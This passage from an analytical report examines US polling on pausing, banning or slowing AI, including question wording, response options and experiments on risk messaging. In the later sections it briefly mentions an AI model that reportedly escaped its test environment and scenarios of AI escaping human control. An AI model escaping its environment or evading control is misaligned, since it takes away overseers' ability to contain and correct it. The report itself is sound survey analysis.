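AIPI also has an interest in the outcome. It works to inform policymakers about AI, and its executive director, Daniel Colson, told Transformer in 2025 that support for "core policy asks" was strong in both parties. That interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, and AIPI published the wordings and crosstabs that make this criticism possible. AIPI defends its polling by citing a 2023 exercise in which YouGov repeated some of its questions and got similar results. But YouGov used identical wording, so the exercise tested the panel, not the questions, which AIPI wrote and reviewed internally. In the online version of the report,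 AIPI makes a more modest claim that the evidence fully supports: "The size of the oversight majority depends on the question".

### When two answers are enough

A binary question can still be the right one to ask, because legislators seldom choose among several policies at once. They often vote for or against one bill, and if it fails, the existing law stays in force. If Congress voted on a ban when no standards bill was likely, a voter who preferred standards but would take the ban over nothing should count as a supporter of the ban. A senator shown only first choices would see 24% support for the ban, which would badly understate it.

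In 2025 Congress considered a provision, known as a moratorium, that would have stopped states from regulating AI but would not have paused AI itself. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reports a survey on that provision for the Institute for Family Studies. Support was 18% to 20% in each income bracket. Respondents faced the same two choices as a senator deciding whether to keep the provision or strike it.

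This defence works only if the second answer describes what would happen if the bill failed, and AIPI's "no regulation" option doesn't. In June 2026 a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already had agreements to test several companies' models, as AIPI explained elsewhere in the same questionnaire. The option also put all responsibility for illegal activity on users, which sounds more like a new legal protection for developers than the absence of new law. The ban would probably lead the actual status quo by less than 63% to 17%.

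Questions that offer only "support" and "oppose" leave respondents to imagine the alternative. Among those who took a side, 80% supported Verasight's proposal for a pause until stronger regulations were in place, close to the 79% who preferred the ban to no regulation. People asked only about a pause may picture unregulated AI as the alternative, but the two surveys differ in too many ways to settle this. However, 31% of Verasight's respondents supported the pause only "somewhat", and 36% strongly. The lukewarm supporters seem the most likely to switch if a pollster offers them safety standards.

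In a legislature, whoever sets the agenda decides which alternatives come to a vote. If legislators voted the way AIPI's respondents answered, safety standards would beat both a ban and no regulation. Voting theorists call an option that beats every alternative head-to-head a Condorcet winner. The ban would pass if the only alternative were no regulation but fail if someone moved to replace it with standards, so its sponsors would have a reason to keep a standards bill off the floor.

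### What extra options do

Offering more answers lets people choose one closer to what they think, but it makes the results harder to interpret. AIPI offered three answers on state regulation of AI: 20% would let states set their own rules, 16% would not let them regulate AI, and 50% would let them do so until Congress passes a federal law. AIPI adds the 50% to the 20% and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. An opponent of state regulation could just as accurately add the 50% to the 16% and report that 66% want states to stop regulating AI once Congress has acted.

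Some of the people in the middle may have no opinion. In *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith asked respondents who had chosen the midpoint of a scale follow-up questions to learn whether they were neutral or had no view. The vast majority had no view, and the researchers call them "face-saving don't knows". Survey methodologists disagree about how far to generalise from this. In *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data*, O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic describe one camp that thinks a middle option is necessary for accuracy and another that thinks it gives people an "easy out". According to *Scale sensitive response behavior*, an article in Survey Practice, people choose the middle for many reasons, not necessarily because they lack an opinion.

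That research concerns answers such as "neither agree nor disagree", whereas safety standards are an actual policy, and someone who picks them has at least rejected the alternative. But the share who were not sure about the ban fell from 19% to 13% when the alternative was safety standards instead of no regulation. Some of those people may have disliked both of the earlier options and preferred the new one. Others may have had no view and picked the policy that sounded safe. AIPI's figures are compatible with either explanation.

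The pollster's choice of options also determines which one looks like the compromise. Standards fall between no regulation and a ban, but in a list that ran from standards to a permanent ban, AIPI's temporary ban would be the compromise.

Finally, similar options take votes from each other. In the data-centre reconstruction, 48% liked guardrails best and 45% wanted no data centres. Suppose a pollster listed safety guardrails and job protections as separate options, and the 48% divided evenly between them. Each would get 24%, and "no data centres" would top the poll with 45%, even though 55% still preferred a data centre with guardrails to none. Pairings and separate ratings of each policy both avoid this problem, but separate ratings let people approve of overlapping policies without choosing between them. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman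 AI* (2025), for example, reports 73% support for slow, regulated development and 64% for an immediate pause.

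## Questions about speed: too fast, slower or stop

In four American polls from 2026, between 63% and 71% of respondents said that AI was developing too fast. These figures don't measure support for slowing AI down, because respondents were asked only to judge its current pace. When pollsters have asked what should happen next, between 35% and about 80% of respondents have chosen the more cautious answer. Much of that variation seems to depend on which downsides of caution the question mentions.

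### What "not sure" does to the figures

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, conducted the most recent of the four polls, questioning 2,140 adults from a probability panel on 24–28 September. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The Associated Press story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% answered "about right".

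In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% said "about the right pace", 2% said "too slowly" and 16% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov, which runs a regular poll with The Economist, got 65% for "too quickly" at the end of May. The Sentience Institute, a think tank, has an older result from its survey of American views on AI, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The last column of the table excludes respondents who did not judge the pace.

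| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No judgement | "Too fast" among those who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The three 2026 figures for "too fast" are within 2 points of each other, but the other answers differ more. In Pew's poll, three times as many people thought AI was moving too fast as thought its pace was about right or too slow (63% to 21%). In AP-NORC's poll, the ratio was less than two to one (64% to 35%). Excluding Pew's unsure respondents raises its "too quickly" share from 63% to 75%. If Pew had made those respondents pick a speed, the share could have been anywhere from 63% to 79%.

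The two polls suggest how people without a view may answer when they have to choose. AP-NORC had 8 points more than Pew for "about right", 6 more for "too slow" and only 1 more for "too fast". Perhaps most people who would have said "not sure" chose "about right" or "too slow" instead. But the polls were seven months apart and used different wordings, so a change in opinion or the wording may explain some of the difference. To isolate the effect of offering "not sure", a pollster would have to offer it to only a random half of one sample.

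The share of people who are unsure also depends on the question's topic. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a probability survey from February and March, 1% were unsure about how much the government had regulated AI, while 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. People seem to find it easy to say that there is too much or too little of something, as questions about pace require, even when they don't know which institution should act.

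### Small changes and party differences

Three weeks before its 65% reading, YouGov had found 71% saying that AI was moving too fast. It describes the earlier question only as "similar". If both polls had samples as large as YouGov's July survey, which covered 1,559 adult citizens from its opt-in panel (YouGov, 2026), the simple margin of error on the difference would be about 3.3 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole 6-point drop, but a change in wording easily could, so the two readings do not show that Americans became more relaxed about AI in May.

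The change since 2023 is more convincing. The Sentience Institute recorded 19% of people as unsure and Pew recorded 16%, so how they treated "not sure" answers can't account for much of the rise in "too fast" answers from 49% to 63%. The share content with the pace fell from 30% to 19%. The two organisations drew their own samples and wrote their own questions, so the exact size of the rise is doubtful, but a 14-point difference is large.

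A stable national figure can also conceal changes within each party. At the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, those shares were 76% and 54%, so the gap between the parties grew from 5 points to 22 while the overall figure barely changed. President Trump had by then publicly resisted a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed him. The polls' different panels and wordings could also have produced part of the gap.

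### Why "too fast" is not a vote for a policy

People who say AI is developing too fast may want different policies. Some might want a pause, safety standards, retraining for workers or a law about children's use of chatbots. Others might distrust the government so much that they want it to do nothing.

Ortutay and Sanders quote two people with different complaints, either of which could lead a person to answer "too fast". Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worries most about self-driving trucks taking jobs, including his own. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, is frustrated that the president opposes regulation. A six-month pause on training large models would do little for a driver whose employer can already buy self-driving trucks, and a licensing law for developers might not help that driver any more than the pause would.

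Many people who dislike the pace also expect good things from AI. In the YouGov poll from the end of May, 65% agreed that AI would open up new ways of doing things that people cannot yet imagine. The same share said AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 30% must have said both (65 + 65 − 100). Only 22% agreed that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence, so at least 43% thought AI was advancing too quickly but did not agree with that prediction (65 − 22).

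AP-NORC's respondents gave similarly mixed answers when they rated priorities for the government. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Roughly half said so of promoting technological innovation. Since 64% also thought development was too fast, at least about one adult in seven objected to the pace and still wanted the government to promote innovation.

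For some people, "too fast" may mean "faster than the rules". Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports that in June and July 2026, 68% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said too much. These shares are similar to AP-NORC's 64%, 27% and 8% on pace. One would expect this if both questions measured a general feeling that AI has got ahead of the authorities, though it doesn't prove that the same people gave the matching answers. More regulation would satisfy that feeling even if laboratories kept working at the same speed.

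Pollsters also ask whether AI is developing faster than people expected, which sounds similar to asking whether it is developing too fast but involves no criticism. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that a slight majority of Americans thought it was developing faster than they had expected. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling company Public First got 51% for much the same answer two years earlier. A patient delighted by a new AI-designed drug could give this answer. The 51% measures surprise, so a headline reporting it as "too fast" would add a criticism that respondents had not expressed.

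### Slowing AI and stopping it

Polls that ask about action generally find more support for slowing AI than for stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This fits the AI Policy Institute pairings, in which voters preferred safety standards to a temporary ban.

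A six-month pause still doesn't fit clearly under either slowing or stopping. It stops development while it lasts but slows progress over several years, so a respondent who favours one could reasonably describe it either way. To separate supporters of the pause from people who want laboratories to keep training models, but more slowly, pollsters must name the pause in the question and state how it ends.

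In Public First's survey of May 2024, about a third of Americans wanted to slow the development of advanced AI, about a third wanted to continue at the existing pace, and only a small minority wanted to go faster. The question came in a part of the survey about superintelligence, which just 23% thought it was a good idea to try to create. So some people who didn't endorse that goal were still willing to keep developing advanced AI at the same pace, which suggests that disapproving of a technology is different from wanting to slow it.

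Public First also asked about a ban on new AI research, as part of a long list of policies. For each policy, people could say that it should happen now, that it was unnecessary for the moment but might be needed later, or that it was a bad idea. More people called the ban a bad idea (35%) than wanted it immediately (22%), which was true of only two other policies. Around half the population was open to a ban at some point. A plain "support or oppose" question would not have shown how many people might accept one later.

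Support for stopping depends even more on what would be stopped. Public First's ban on "new research into AI" would cover work on medical scans and weather forecasts. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 63% supported a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, almost three times the share who wanted Public First's ban straight away. The surveys also differed in their answer options and dates, but the breadth of the ban probably explains much of the gap. A person can want AI in general to continue more slowly and also want one kind of AI never to be built.

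### When each speed comes with a reason

Some pollsters attach a reason or a drawback to each speed and make respondents choose. Unlike the question about speed alone, this gives people something to weigh, but the result then depends on which reasons and drawbacks the pollster picks.

| Survey | Cautious option | Fast option | Cautious | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, January 2024 | Slow down because of safety risks | Speed up for better lives and richer economies | 47% | 24% |
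| Public First, May 2024 | Develop responsibly, even if China takes the lead | Develop rapidly to have the most powerful systems | 35% | 43% |
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Go slowly and get it right, even if breakthroughs come later | Go quickly for breakthroughs, even with mistakes | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |

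The two questions that mention China gave opposite results. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in which China appeared only as a reason to hurry. A voter could choose the careful approach and still assume that the United States would stay ahead. Public First's question ruled out that assumption, because its cautious option was for the country to develop AI responsibly even if that meant going more slowly and "letting other countries like China take the lead".

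Excluding the 22% who didn't know, 45% of Public First's respondents chose the cautious option, compared with about 80% of Fox's. The surveys were 19 months apart, and one covered adults while the other covered registered voters. Opinion may have become more cautious in that time. But a 35-point gap is hard to explain without the drawback that Public First included in its question.

Which question is fairer depends on whether caution would give China the lead. It might if the United States slowed down alone. Under an international agreement that also bound Chinese developers, China need not gain the lead, and Public First's question would pose a false choice. Neither survey offered a coordinated slowdown as an option. Public First's result is good evidence that support for caution shrinks when people believe it would make their country lose the lead, but not much evidence about support for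 a pause that every country observes.

When respondents explained their choices to Public First in their own words, those who wanted to stay at the frontier mostly said it would be dangerous to fall behind China. Those who chose responsible development gave a broader mix of reasons, including stolen artwork, racial bias, robots taking over and a general belief that it is wise not to rush. When Public First showed people lists of arguments for each side, almost equal shares agreed with each one. That suggests many respondents found both sides persuasive and might have chosen differently on another day.

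Fox's wording favoured caution in a less obvious way, because hardly anyone wants to be careless. Being careful also doesn't require going slowly. A laboratory could test its models carefully by hiring more testers and still release them on schedule, so a respondent could choose the careful approach without wanting any delay. The headline was nonetheless that voters said to "go slow".

The Axios Harris question did mention delay. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% of respondents chose the slow option, even though breakthroughs might come later. But that option said companies would "get it right the first time", while the fast option came with mistakes. Few people would refuse a short wait for a product that works. The wording assumed that slower development would prevent the mistakes, which is one of the points people disagree on when they argue about a pause.

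The share who chose "slowly", the option without mistakes, ranged from 91% of Baby Boomers to 63% of Millennials. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reported these figures, but the poll did not ask whether AI was advancing too quickly. It asked how companies should develop AI, and a person satisfied with the current pace could have picked "slowly" to avoid mistakes.

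Giving a reason can also lead people to pick a side when they would otherwise be undecided. The Sentience Institute cites a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll in which 72% preferred to slow AI down and 8% preferred to speed it up. In a more detailed version of the question, support for slowing down was still 72%, but support for speeding up was 15%, apparently because the detail gave some undecided people a case for going faster. In Verasight's question, which had a middle position, 24% of all respondents fully favoured a slowdown, another 23% leaned that way, and 10% fully favoured speeding up.

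People can want strict AI regulation, or think it urgent, without wanting development to slow. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 59% of Americans said AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, while 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation. The 59% would include someone who wants strict rules to protect artists' copyright but has no interest in slowing AI. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in a May Fox News poll, 40% of voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% said it was very urgent.

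### Supporting and opposing the same regulation

In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, 71% were in favour of government regulation that slows AI development when asked about support for it, and 37% were opposed when asked about opposition to it. The two figures add up to 108%, which would be impossible if everyone had a settled opinion and read both statements alike.

Imagine that everyone in the country answered both statements. Let *s* be the percentage who would agree only with the statement of support, *o* the percentage who would agree only with the statement of opposition, *b* the percentage who would agree with both and *n* the percentage who would agree with neither. Then:

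- *s* + *b* = 71
- *o* + *b* = 37
- *s* + *o* + *b* + *n* = 100

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third gives *b* = 8 + *n*, so at least 8% of people would agree with both statements, and that share rises by one point for every 1% who would agree with neither. Subtracting the second line from the first gives *s* − *o* = 34. Consistent supporters outnumber consistent opponents by 34 points however many people agree with everything, so acquiescence cannot have created the lead for regulation.

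The tendency to agree with any statement may account for part of the 71%, though. If only the minimum of 8% agreed with both statements, consistent support for regulation that slows AI would be 63% and consistent opposition 29%. Schuman and Presser's results for two statements about crime implied that at least 17% of people would agree with both. If the same share would do so here, consistent support would be 54% and consistent opposition 20%. Consistent support would fall below half only if more than 21% would agree with both statements.

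Some people who agreed with both statements may have had reasons other than politeness or inattention. "Regulation that slows AI development" could mean a three-month safety test or paperwork that protects nobody. A thoughtful person might support the test and oppose the paperwork, and each statement could bring a different example to mind.

The AIMS results also show that people's views on the pace of AI are only loosely tied to the policies they support. In 2023, 49% said AI was developing too fast, while 71% supported regulation that would slow it. Acquiescence probably accounts for some of that difference, since the question about pace did not ask anyone to agree with a statement. Yet even the reduced estimate of support, 54%, is higher than 49%. Some people who did not think AI was developing too fast seem to have wanted the regulation for other reasons and accepted that it would slow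 development.

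## How naming the risks changes the answers

In an autumn 2025 poll, 64% of Americans supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could show that it was safe. Respondents had first read descriptions of AI that equals or surpasses human experts and judged a dozen of its risks, including human extinction. They all saw the same risks, so the survey can't show how much the list added to support for a pause. Experiments that give random groups different accounts of AI can measure such effects, but hardly any have included a question about a pause.

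### What respondents read before the policy questions

Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the think tank behind the 2023 open letter. It recruited them by text message and from an online panel. FLI released the results alongside a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Bryson Gillette classed respondents as "bought in" or "not bought in", so FLI was in effect measuring one of its statement's conditions.

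In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that expert-level AI meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks, such as treating patients or running a research project from start to finish. Superhuman AI meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance" at virtually all mental tasks. These definitions were much more specific than the phrase "some kinds of AI development" in YouGov's 2023 question.

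Each definition came with a note that people disagreed about whether to develop the technology. The note for expert-level AI mentioned "many benefits" and "significant risks", while the one for superhuman AI described the benefits as "enormous" and the risks as "extreme". Respondents also read that many AI researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take months or even weeks.

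They then rated 13 benefits as reasons to develop these systems and 12 risks as reasons not to, before giving their views on policy. Someone who had never thought about superhuman AI would have just considered 25 arguments about it when they reached the policy questions. The near-even split makes the survey fairer than one that lists only dangers, but an even list can still change people's views if they find the dangers more important than the benefits.

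### Rating every policy and choosing one

Respondents rated each approach to AI development separately, so they could support more than one. Seventy-three percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and about as many wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing first. At least 37% supported both heavy regulation and the immediate pause (73 + 64 − 100). They may have wanted a pause now and slow development afterwards, or they may have approved of anything that sounded careful.

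In another question, people had to pick one position on each technology. The table combines Bryson Gillette's groupings with the finer split of the cautious answers in Transformer's article and in Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The figures for "normal business processes" are everyone "bought in" minus the 5% who wanted the fastest development.

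| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is confirmed safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| "Ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 12% | about 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| Remaining respondents | about 4% | about 4% |

The 64% who were "not bought in" to superhuman AI consist of 30% who wanted a permanent ban and 34% who wanted something closer to a pause. On expert-level AI, 57% gave one of those two answers. Bryson Gillette's summary puts the share "bought in" to expert-level AI at just under one in ten, but its detailed results show 17%.

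These figures are far higher than the 21% who chose the AI Policy Institute's temporary ban eight months later. Some people may have passed over that ban because they could choose safety standards instead, or because it would also have stopped new chatbots. FLI asked about two kinds of AI that respondents had just seen described as exceptionally capable, and respondents had recently considered a dozen reasons not to build them. The two surveys don't show which of these differences explain the gap.

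### Twelve risks with nearly the same score

For superhuman AI, 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop it. The same share said this about AI becoming impossible to control, and 65% said it about power becoming concentrated in whoever creates the technology. The other three risks got between 61% and 65%. The six risks of expert-level AI ranged from 59% to 64%, with mass unemployment at 61%.

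Americans may really be about equally concerned about all these things, or they may hardly distinguish between the items on a list of alarming possibilities. In the second case, the 66% figure for extinction is weak evidence of how much extinction in particular concerns them.

Carelessness alone doesn't explain the flat risk scores, because the same people distinguished between the benefits. Curing diseases was considered a good reason to develop expert-level AI by 83% of them, while 57% said the same of creating new institutions for coordination. The respondents who scored best on a quiz about AI also distinguished little between the risks. Their ratings for superhuman AI were higher, but five of the six fell between 75% and 79%.

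The answer scale may explain more. People could say whether each risk was a good reason, but not whether one was a better reason than another. Someone who fears extinction far more than an overly powerful company can rate both as "very good" reasons, with no higher rating available for extinction.

The scale was also easy to misread. It ran from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad", so a hurried person who thinks extinction would be very bad might well tick "very bad". In all, 23% called extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them presumably thought extinction too unlikely to matter. But the share who chose "bad" was between 20% and 25% for each of the 12 risks, from unemployment to the end of humanity, as one would expect if the same people misread the scale each time.

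Answers differ much more from one risk to another when pollsters ask about concern. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) itself cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in which 74% were concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies and 37% were concerned that it could end the human race. People asked about concern probably consider how likely a risk is. FLI invited its respondents to suppose that the risk was real and to say whether it would count against the technology.

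In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found the same difference between likelihood and severity when they asked 4,800 Americans to rate outcomes of AI. Respondents thought existential risks such as human extinction were less likely than immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, but rated the impact of the two as roughly equal if they occurred.

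FLI's ratings are therefore good evidence that roughly two-thirds of Americans accept each of these dangers as an argument against superhuman AI. They don't reliably show that people fear extinction as much as concentration of power, and they can't show which risk leads people to support a pause.

### Articles about benefits and harms

In May 2024, researchers gave about 1,700 Americans one of two mock news articles, each just over 400 words long. One described how AI could improve health care, public safety and education. The other covered the same topics but warned of serious errors, surveillance and students who no longer learned to write. A control group of 1,330 people read only a short definition of AI.

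Everyone then answered on scales from 1 to 7. The article about harms lowered support for further AI development by 0.67 points, while the article about benefits raised it by 0.24. Reading about harms also raised the importance people attached to federal regulation by 0.21 points, about a third of the effect on support for development. Reading about benefits did not significantly lower the importance they attached to regulation.

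The researchers came closest to asking about a pause when they asked people whether they agreed that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise "before releasing more AI applications". The article about harms raised agreement with this statement by 0.31 points. Taken literally, the statement would keep new applications off the market indefinitely, since nobody can foresee every problem. Many people who agreed probably just meant that scientists should be careful.

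The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no such test, so the groups were not quite comparable by the end. If impatient people feel differently about AI, removing them from only two of the three groups would distort the comparison. The effects also apply only to people who read the article, and many newspaper readers read only the headline.

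A poll question usually has room for only one sentence about risk, which seems to change answers much less. In an earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman and colleagues, 2021), some people read that AI might solve many of the world's problems and others that it "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one and 58% with neither. Adding pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. These effects are similar in size to the 4-point rise in support for a pause when YouGov mentioned the 2023 letter and its "profound risks".

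Good news about AI sometimes reduces support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to see positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies to firms and others adopting AI-enabled technology. The article about AI's benefits did not lower support for regulation, perhaps because people can welcome better medical care and still want someone to check the AI that provides it.

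### Speeches about jobs, and what remained two months later

The largest of these experiments to measure policy views tested political rhetoric about jobs. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They preregistered the experiment, meaning they recorded their plan before collecting the data.

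Respondents read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain, described both sets of effects and promised both kinds of policy.

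Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, gave their reasons and chose whether to support one of three petitions. Among people who had read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows, in percentage points, how each statement changed the answers.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
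|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The balanced statement still raised the demand for intervention compared with telling people nothing. This is a reason to suspect that FLI's balanced lists of benefits and risks also had some effect on answers to its policy questions. But an experiment about jobs can't show how large that effect was or whether it would apply to a pause.

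"Intervention" is also a broad term that could mean restraining AI, retraining workers or paying companies to innovate. People who read the balanced statement became more supportive of tax credits for innovation. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. Reading anything about AI and work may have made people more willing to tick policies on a list.

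About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did so on Change.org, the petition website. Part of the drop may be due to the link, which appeared only on the survey's last screen. But the gap is also a reason not to treat poll support for a pause as readiness to act.

Battiston and colleagues went back to 2,991 of their respondents about two months later. By then the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene, or in their support for any specific policy. If the four groups were of equal size, each would have had about 750 people, and the margin of error on the difference between two of them would be

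1.96 × √(2 × 0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 750) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 points. The researchers would probably have noticed if the whole 6.7-point effect of the pessimistic statement had survived, but they could have missed a remnant of 2 or 3 points. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government came between the two surveys, and may have pushed a few paragraphs about AI out of people's minds.

Warnings about job losses don't always worry people, even on the day they hear them. In an experiment from March 2024, researchers told random groups of Americans that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people stayed largely unworried even when told it could happen soon, and quotes the conclusion that beliefs about the risks of automation are "stubborn". Politicians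 who promise to act on those risks may have more influence than experts who predict a date.

### Catastrophic risks and support for a pause

One experiment measured how risk messages affected support for a six-month pause. Johanna describes it in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. The experiment, run for a master's dissertation at Oxford, randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping control. One version focused on the danger, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and a mixed version moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read no article.

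All the groups then answered a pause question modelled on the one Elsey and Moss used in 2023. The frightening article had the strongest effect on both support for a pause and worry. Among those who read it, 9% rated the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% in the control group.

The pattern was different for regulation. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the hopeful one raised it at least as much as the frightening one. Johanna attributes this partly to readers of the hopeful article thinking that regulation would work, and partly to their finding the article more credible. If that is right, messages about danger and about solutions can lead people towards different policies, because someone who believes the danger can be managed has a reason to want a regulator and less reason to want a halt.

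The evidence for this is thin, though. With about 300 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two percentages near 50% is about 8 points. The experiment used only one article of each kind, so any other difference between the texts could have produced the results. People who reported feeling afraid were more likely to support a pause, but the experiment randomised only which article people read, and those who already wanted a pause may have been readier to feel afraid. Johanna also urges caution, saying that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Because all three articles warned of both misuse and loss of control, the experiment can't show which danger mattered.

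Hoes and Gilardi isolated existential risk more cleanly, but their main results concern beliefs about AI, not policy. In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people five headlines about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, or no headlines. The existential headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Mentioning extinction in a poll therefore makes people think it more plausible, but probably doesn't make them less concerned about jobs and misinformation.

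Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people to see which had the most potential to mobilise the public. Risks to jobs and to children ranked highest, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. In FLI's survey, extinction tied for first place among reasons not to build superhuman AI.

Both results could be right, because a person can consider extinction a strong argument against a technology without feeling moved to write to a senator about it. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond best to dangers they can relate to their own lives. These explanations come from psychological research on other subjects, and the message test doesn't show which of them applies.

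*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a study of stories about people harmed by AI, supports the last explanation. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories built on statistics. Participants found the individual stories more vivid, which seemed to account for the difference. Extinction has no identifiable victims yet. The study measured concern, so it doesn't show whether a vivid story would also increase support for a law.

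The political consultancy Engagious drew a similar lesson from focus groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026, which used dials to record reactions to messages about AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and leaving future catastrophes until last. This order is meant to win support for safety guardrails, not for a pause, and focus groups are too small to show how many people a message would persuade. But a pollster who happened to ask questions in that order would be using a sequence that professionals chose to persuade people.

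### Rivalry with China

Opponents of a pause usually name a different risk, that China would overtake the United States. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment on this risk, run before ChatGPT's release. All respondents read that an AI arms race was beginning. One random group then read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. Another read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. A third read the same warning about war with an appeal by Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people. Respondents said whether they agreed with investing more in military AI and with cooperating with China.

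The call to stay ahead had no clear effect on either answer. The warning with Musk's quotation reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but the warning with Hawking's had no noticeable effect on it. Since both warned of the same war, the danger alone can't explain the difference. Musk may have been more persuasive, Hawking's appeal may have distracted people from the policy, or the one clear effect among six comparisons may be partly due to chance.

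Many respondents also saw no conflict between the two policies. Agreement with one was almost unrelated to agreement with the other, and 29% of those who favoured cooperation favoured more military investment too. Support for beating China in a poll therefore can't be read as opposition to an agreement with China.

More recent surveys ask about rivalry without randomising it. In spring 2025, 72% of Americans rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about China becoming the leader at 6 or more, according to *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) by the research organisation RAND. RAND concluded that the public broadly agreed with the White House about the race, but the questions did not mention anything people would have to give up to win it.

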